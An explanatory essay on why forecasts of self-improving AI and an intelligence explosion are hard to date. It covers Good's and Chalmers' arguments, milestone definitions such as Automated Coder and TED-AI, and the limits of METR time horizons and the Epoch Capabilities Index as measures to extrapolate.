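# Why timelines for self-improving AI are hard to forecast from present progress

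## What an intelligence explosion is and which event a forecast dates

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each generation of systems would help to make a better one, which would then help more. Writers call this process recursive self-improvement, and some use the phrase very broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the extreme outcome, in which AI's help grows strong enough to make progress very fast.

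The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, but for decades few academics took it up. It became a practical question once AI companies began to use their own models to write code and run experiments. By autumn 2026, people with much the same public evidence were giving very different answers. In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger. Two months later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. That estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to change its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*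 that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of that somewhat below one half.

Some of this is disagreement about evidence. But Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, while Lifland and colleagues estimated when one kind of AI would arrive, so both could be right.

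### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

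The steps of Good's argument before the last are hard to fault, but he asserted the last one, with the word "unquestionably", without arguing for it. Even if a machine can design a better one, the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the premise that Good needed and named it the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also gave an example of how it could fail, in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above the starting point, so there would be no explosion.

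The thesis could also fail because returns diminish, because intelligence has an upper limit, or because the more intelligent system is not the better designer. Chalmers replied that the thesis need not hold for every possible system or forever. It only has to hold for one class of AI systems, for as many rounds of improvement as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. That seems right, and it rescues much of the argument. But whether a particular class of systems gains enough per round has to be measured, and Good's definition cannot settle it. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion from economics. They single out Good's "unquestionably" and answer that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck, meaning an input whose shortage limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are.

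### Training, compute and capability

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which works through data or practice tasks while a procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its results. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Companies also need compute to run the finished models, and they use a large part of their compute, called experimental compute, to test research ideas.

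A model can improve because its developers used more compute or because they used it better. Algorithmic efficiency measures how well they used it, and it rises as the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure, the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with ten times the compute, on algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

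Effective compute, unlike a plain physical quantity, depends on having a way to tell when two capabilities are the same. Without one, nobody can say that one algorithm needs a third of the compute another does to reach "the same capability". The AI Futures Project made this point in August 2026, and added that a single figure for training compute was becoming a doubtful guide to capability anyway. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a chart of effective compute depends on which tasks somebody chose.

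The feedback behind an intelligence explosion requires AI to do only some tasks, so it matters a lot which tasks AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research. Chalmers drew a similar distinction sixteen years earlier. He pointed out that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need the concept of intelligence if some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and the capacities people care about rise with it. Whether they do has to be checked for each one, and the capacity to do science is more likely to rise this way than the capacity for wisdom.

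### How a trend becomes a date

Anyone who forecasts by extending present progress has to pick a measure of progress, find a trend in its past values, and decide which value of the measure stands for the event. The forecast date is when the trend reaches that value. This date holds only if the inputs behind the trend, such as compute, researchers and data, keep growing as they have. AI already does part of the research, so the forecaster also has to estimate how much that feedback will strengthen as AI improves.

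Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offer a version simple enough to do by hand. It measures coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could stand in for a company's programmers at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. With a doubling time of ten months, it would take 42. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure their fuller model gives, adds only three and a half months to the original answer, so in this case the doubling time matters far more than the threshold. The hand calculation assumes that the inputs keep growing and that the feedback adds nothing extra, while the fuller model has terms for both.

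With other measures, the main weakness is the choice of threshold. The same group used to rely on time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. It is unclear what time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, and the three authors doubt whether any finite value would.

A forecaster has to choose the event first, because it determines the threshold used in the calculation. If the event is vague, the threshold is too, and fitting the trend line more carefully will not make it precise.

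### The milestones in use

The AI Futures Project defines its main milestones by what a company would rather give up. An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds a more exact test. If the AI were dropped into the present day, it would have to be as productive working without people as the company's human coders are working without AI, using no more than 5 percent of the company's compute. Both sides of that comparison are hypothetical, so a company could have an Automated Coder and still employ all its engineers. People and AI together may well do better than either alone.

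A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same kind of standard for research as a whole. Lifland and colleagues write that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The 2025 test depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. With 1 percent of the company's compute, the AI must match a staff whose members are all as good as the top researcher. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

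The AI Futures Project's next milestone is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to take over 95 percent of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using no more than half of the country's AI compute.

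Cunningham and colleagues instead define events by cost and by the shape of growth. They call research automatable when AI can by itself make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. This milestone is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and either could come first. Research would become automatable first if AI matched ordinary researchers at the same price without being superhuman. The Superhuman AI Researcher could come first if an AI as good as the very best researchers fit within 1 percent of a giant company's compute but still cost more than the people it replaced.

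Their other two terms describe a path of growth rather than a machine. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human researchers, compute or any other outside input. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most other writers on AI use it for any very rapid AI-driven acceleration, and the strict sense is better called growth without limit.

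### Why one milestone does not bring the next

An Automated Coder removes one kind of work from AI research. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments still use compute. In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in coding matter less and less once an Automated Coder exists, because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

People most dispute the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a TED-AI. An AI could outdo every AI researcher and still see poorly or handle clients badly, since improving algorithms requires little vision or client work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could plausibly spread across work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, while harder-to-check work lagged for lack of data. Mowshowitz expects any such lag to be too short to plan around, because whoever has a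 Superhuman AI Researcher will use it to build better AI and so will quickly have a TED-AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI as good as the best AI researchers in at most a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

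They may be right about the speed, but that depends on how strong the feedback is and how well its gains carry over to other work, and both need evidence. Even the AI Futures Project, which also expects a short gap, treats the two events separately. Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 and give a TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In their subtitle, they write that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. A reader who takes this to mean that AI will probably be able to do all office work by then is confusing the likely event with one that has roughly even odds.

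Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Research speeds up suddenly when AI takes over the work, because far more labour becomes available. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states that progress then accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles its output, and otherwise may slow down again. In some simulations by the AI Futures Project, the passage from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the explosion dies out and resumes only with more compute. Regulation or slow adoption may also keep research that AI could do in human hands, as Cunningham and colleagues note in their definition.

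Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before any Superhuman AI Researcher exists. Its definition requires the number of human researchers to stay constant, but that number need not be zero. If AI made a fixed staff productive enough, the acceleration could begin while people still did essential work. Fast or even accelerating progress doesn't prove that it has begun, because AI companies have been adding staff and compute every year, and that alone can speed up progress.

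The date of a forecast depends partly on which inputs the forecaster assumes AI will improve. Forethought separates three loops, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build the chip factories. Software has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. These loops could produce three quite different intelligence explosions. Someone who thinks the software loop is too weak to sustain itself may still expect a later, slower explosion once AI also improves chip design or the whole supply chain. Two forecasters who agree on everything about software can therefore give dates many years apart.

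Growth without limit is even further off, and it probably isn't an event at all. Acceleration can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will speed up some parts of model training much more than others, and the slower parts will then limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs a model on its chips already gets half of the performance the hardware can deliver, better code can at most double it. Even acceleration that never stops need not reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works through a case in which the rate of improvement is proportional to capability multiplied by its own logarithm. Capability then grows as a double exponential, which means that its number of digits grows roughly exponentially. This eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential, but capability is still finite on every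 date. The paper's author doubts that anyone in the field believes real capabilities will become infinite. If the curve in a model goes vertical at some date, something the model leaves out must take over before then.

### What wording does to a date

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed a large number of AI researchers and got very different answers to questions that seem to mean the same thing. The AI Futures Project reports that the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

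The two medians lie 69 years apart, with the one for occupations later. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every possible task could fill every occupation, and the occupations milestone should come no later than the tasks milestone. The gap therefore cannot reflect a considered view about technology. Perhaps respondents who read "occupations" thought of nurses and judges, and of everything that might keep people in those jobs, while those who read "tasks" thought of tests that a machine could pass. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

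The survey's respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2026, so 2047 and 2116 are too old to use as current estimates. The survey is still useful evidence of how people answer such questions. Professional forecasters also have trouble with wording. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, "Superhuman AI Researcher" meant an AI equal to a company's best researchers, but thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous. By December 2025 the group had dropped both multipliers but kept the name, so its early dates for this milestone refer to a harder event than its later ones.

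Definitions of "superintelligence" vary even more. Chalmers defines it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project requires a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, describes it as AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project would call a TED-AI. Mowshowitz even applies the word to an AI that can fully automate AI research. Comparing "superintelligence" dates from these four would be nearly meaningless.

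### A checklist for a well-posed forecast

Anyone making or judging a forecast of this kind can ask for four things.

1. The event. It should be one milestone, with a definition, and if the event is an acceleration the forecaster should say whether it comes from software alone or from chips and factories too. "AGI", "superintelligence" and "the intelligence explosion" do not qualify without further words.

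2. A test of whether it has happened. No company is going to dismiss its researchers to find out whether it has a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the definition needs some observable stand-in that people who disagree today would accept later. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a good model of how to do this to someone else's prediction. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. The post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives that phrase an explicit meaning and then puts the chance at around 6 percent.

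3. The conditions. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite. It now forecasts on the assumption that things go as fast as is technically feasible. Such a date says less about the actual future than it seems to. If an event has a 60 percent chance by some year without a slowdown, and a slowdown has a 25 percent chance, then the forecast supports only 45 percent, plus whatever chance remains if the slowdown happens. The conditions should also be narrow. Chalmers made the argument for superintelligence conditional on the absence of "defeaters" such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and refused to count as a defeater just anything that would stop it, because the claim would then be nearly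 trivial.

4. A probability for each date. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That is a date with a probability, rough as it is, and so it is possible to say that the less probable thing happened. A single year hides too much. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a full spread in December 2025 for the automation of coding, the middle of it was 2032, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of waiting until after 2085.

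## Choosing a measure of progress and extending its trend

A forecaster who has chosen an event to predict needs a measure of progress to extend towards it. In 2026, much of the argument relied on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Both have risen for years along lines that look fairly straight on a suitably scaled chart. Extending those lines is easy, but it is harder to know what their values represent and how inaccurate they may be.

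### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out which of four file names is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Every task has a scoring rule that a computer can apply.

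Next, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. This measure excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

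The AI models then try the same tasks, about eight times each, and every try counts as a pass or a fail. Models tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones. To turn that pattern into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the input is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h and β together determine the horizon for any other success rate. For example, the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when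 β is 1.

In the 2025 data, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an AI runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it did, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth of it. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

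The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates, on a vertical axis where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line then means a constant doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

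### What an hour of horizon means

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works alone. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

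The hours also reflect how long tasks take people who are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code is far quicker. On a set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better. Anyone forecasting when AI could replace experienced staff therefore has to decide whether to set the threshold in outsiders' hours or in those of experienced staff. A factor of 5 to 18 is about 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the choice moves the forecast date by 9 to 17 months.

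Equal steps on a chart of time horizons may not be equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a method that lets this line bend. The line stayed close to straight over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

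This matters most when extending the line into the future. METR's tasks stopped at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relation between length and difficulty. If difficulty again rose little with length, horizons could shoot up with little real improvement, and if it rose steeply, they would stall. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and rescaled the result, it was almost identical to METR's line. The past trend therefore seems to track some real ability fairly well. The conversion into hours is less reliable, and a threshold such as "one working year" depends on it.

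### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

METR has to pay people to complete tasks while it times them, so it can only use tasks that somebody can afford to time. The ECI uses existing benchmark scores, but each benchmark only distinguishes between models within a narrow range of ability. For example, two weak models both score zero on a hard mathematics test, and two strong ones both get close to full marks on an easy one.

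Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by linking 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a new one. B then links A to C, even though A and C share no test. Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

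score = σ(α × (C − D))

Each model is given a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when the two are equal. A computer finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume steady progress over time. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rose along a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

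The units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale, and they did so by giving an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66 percent more capable, since a different zero would give a different percentage. Epoch's public index uses another scaling, with scores in the 160s for leading models in autumn 2026. Comparisons between gaps don't depend on the choice of scale, so it is safe to say that a year's progress has been about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

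A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by field. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so someone forecasting an Automated Coder would rank Fable 5.1 first. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, built largely on internal benchmarks. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

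AI progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential on METR's chart, though both can describe the same models. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in line with the score. A yearly gain of 0.55 units then corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or one doubling about every four months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. The two charts suggest he is right, in which case "exponential" describes the scale as much as the AI. Extending a trend gives the date on which AI will reach some value on the chosen scale, but not how much better the AI will be by then.

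### Errors at the frontier

Horizon estimates are least certain for the newest models, which are the ones a forecast starts from. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its results page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

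In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, received an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because fitting a curve requires failures as well as passes, and the strongest models failed few of the tasks.

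In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, and examined other possible sources of error. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35 percent. About one in five of the task lengths that METR's researchers estimated is also wrong by more than a factor of four. Because the largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, the best models' horizons are probably somewhat too long.

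A model's measured time horizon can fall when its record improves. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with passes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's formula, success on very easy tasks is nearly certain, so occasional failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50 percent mark at a longer task length.

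Most such errors shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope much. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could still bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

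Changing the tasks did change the slope of the trend. Between version 1.0 and version 1.1, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. Over seven doublings, that difference moves a forecast by about eight months. Kwa and colleagues had found a larger effect in 2025 when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding tasks. It gave a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 for METR's own tasks.

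SWE-bench Verified has since stopped being a useful measure of progress. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, so a better model could score only slightly higher. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks rejected correct solutions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had already reached its limit. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93 percent. Anyone who extended the most recent part of that trend would have concluded that AI progress had nearly stopped.

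By autumn, METR's tasks were also becoming less useful as a measure. To judge Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a task in which the AI tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements. The new set adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the newest figures from the news site The Information, which reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about one working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

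### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster decides that the event will come when the 50 percent horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. That is 125 times Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, or nearly seven doublings. Those doublings would take 28 months if each took four months, and 49 months if each took seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure, the event would come in September 2028 or June 2030. Starting from the ends of METR's interval instead of 16 hours would spread the dates further apart.

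| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 32 | 55 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 21 | 36 |

For the same model and threshold, two defensible doubling times thus give dates as far apart as February 2028 and December 2030. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent makes every date later. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, reaching 2,000 hours takes 2.3 more doublings, which adds 9 months at the fast pace and 16 months at the slow one.

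The November figures can be used as a rough check. Growing from a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take 20 months and end in July 2028. That is close to the September 2028 date calculated in May from four-month doublings, as expected if the horizon kept up that pace over the summer.

### Which years to count

The doubling times of four months and seven months come from the same chart, read over different periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began to grow 40 percent faster that October. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for a similar acceleration in four measures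 of capability and found it in three, mostly in coding and mathematics.

A trend line that starts in 2024 uses the years most like the present, but it has fewer data points than one that starts in 2019, and a forecaster who picks 2024 already knows that progress was fast from then on. The best way to choose between them is probably to ask what caused the speedup and whether that cause will last.

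*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, attributes the rise in horizon growth from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold afterwards to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their compute. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute, so the post predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. The argument is good because it makes a prediction, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

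Cotra's forecast shows how the older data can mislead. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster pace was real, and gave a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. A horizon of one working week by November would be at the upper end of her original range.

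### Why past data fit several curves

All these calculations assume exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. Each doubling could instead take less time than the last, or growth could level off. METR found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time. It excluded a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowdown.

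The lack of a slowdown is very little evidence of where a ceiling might be. On an S-shaped growth curve, growth runs at the exponential rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unused. If the ceiling were 2,000 hours, growth for a model at 16 hours would still run at 99.2 percent of the exponential rate. If it were 160 hours, growth would run at 90 percent. Nobody could detect either slowdown when the interval for a single model stretches from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR notes that small differences in the early data can give very different ceilings.

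Acceleration is nearly as hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, included a chart of scores for the company's models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with several sets of trend lines. A one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted the points quite well. The choice of trend lines greatly affects a forecast, because a jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope saves more time the further away the threshold is.

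Besides curve fitting, there are conceptual arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. A person who can run a project for a year can probably run one for two, so at some point extra length may stop adding much difficulty. An AI that could sustain work in the same way would have no finite horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a related argument from the slope β, which describes how quickly success falls off with task length. If an AI's success falls off no faster than people's does, its horizon measured against theirs could become infinite on a finite date. By that measure, Claude 4.5 had roughly caught up with people. But the trend in the slopes is noisy, and even this paper favors extrapolating the horizon itself.

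### The model behind AI 2027

The timelines model behind the scenario *AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to a curve of this kind, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours takes 21 months on this curve, compared with 28 months if the doubling time stays constant.

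In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal criticized the model, partly because such a curve becomes infinite after a fixed time, however weak AI is at the start. An AI with a horizon of one minute would need 17 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, which would take 33 months. That is only a year longer than an AI that starts at 16 hours would need, although the second AI's horizon is 960 times as long. With a constant doubling time of four months, the head start would be worth 40 months. A forecast built on the accelerating curve therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10 percent cut in each doubling time, and hardly at all on the evidence about present AI. This is a serious fault in a forecasting tool, though growth may still turn out to accelerate.

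Early results also fell behind the schedule. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. Another reader replied that the *AI 2027* curve put the horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 still reached only a little over an hour. A similar curve with a slower first doubling would fit these results, so they are stronger evidence against the dates than against the curve's shape.

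Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism by comparing extrapolated horizons with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated using the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* curve, the ratios were 111 and 114. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every four months, they lag the extrapolation by about 20 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, and the lag will keep growing if this continues.

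### Uplift and revenue in place of the horizon

A forecaster who knew the right curve would still have to choose which horizon to extrapolate to. The AI Futures Project once called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*), but the group has never had a firm idea of what that horizon should be. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change moved his forecast date more than six months earlier.

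In August, Lifland and colleagues named another weakness besides the unknown threshold. People disagree strongly about whether the horizon trend accelerates, and their answers lead to very different dates. The group kept the horizon in its model but added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives, and it favoured uplift.

Uplift has a better threshold, since an Automated Coder's effect on programmers' speed is easier to guess than its horizon, but the uncertainty is instead in uplift's present value. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found by a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards, and the average of 4 from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The hand calculation that starts from 2 gave 21 months to an Automated Coder. Starting from 4 would shorten this to 13 months, and starting from 1.2 would lengthen it to 33. Uplift therefore gives a wide range too,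 which better measurements of present uplift would narrow.

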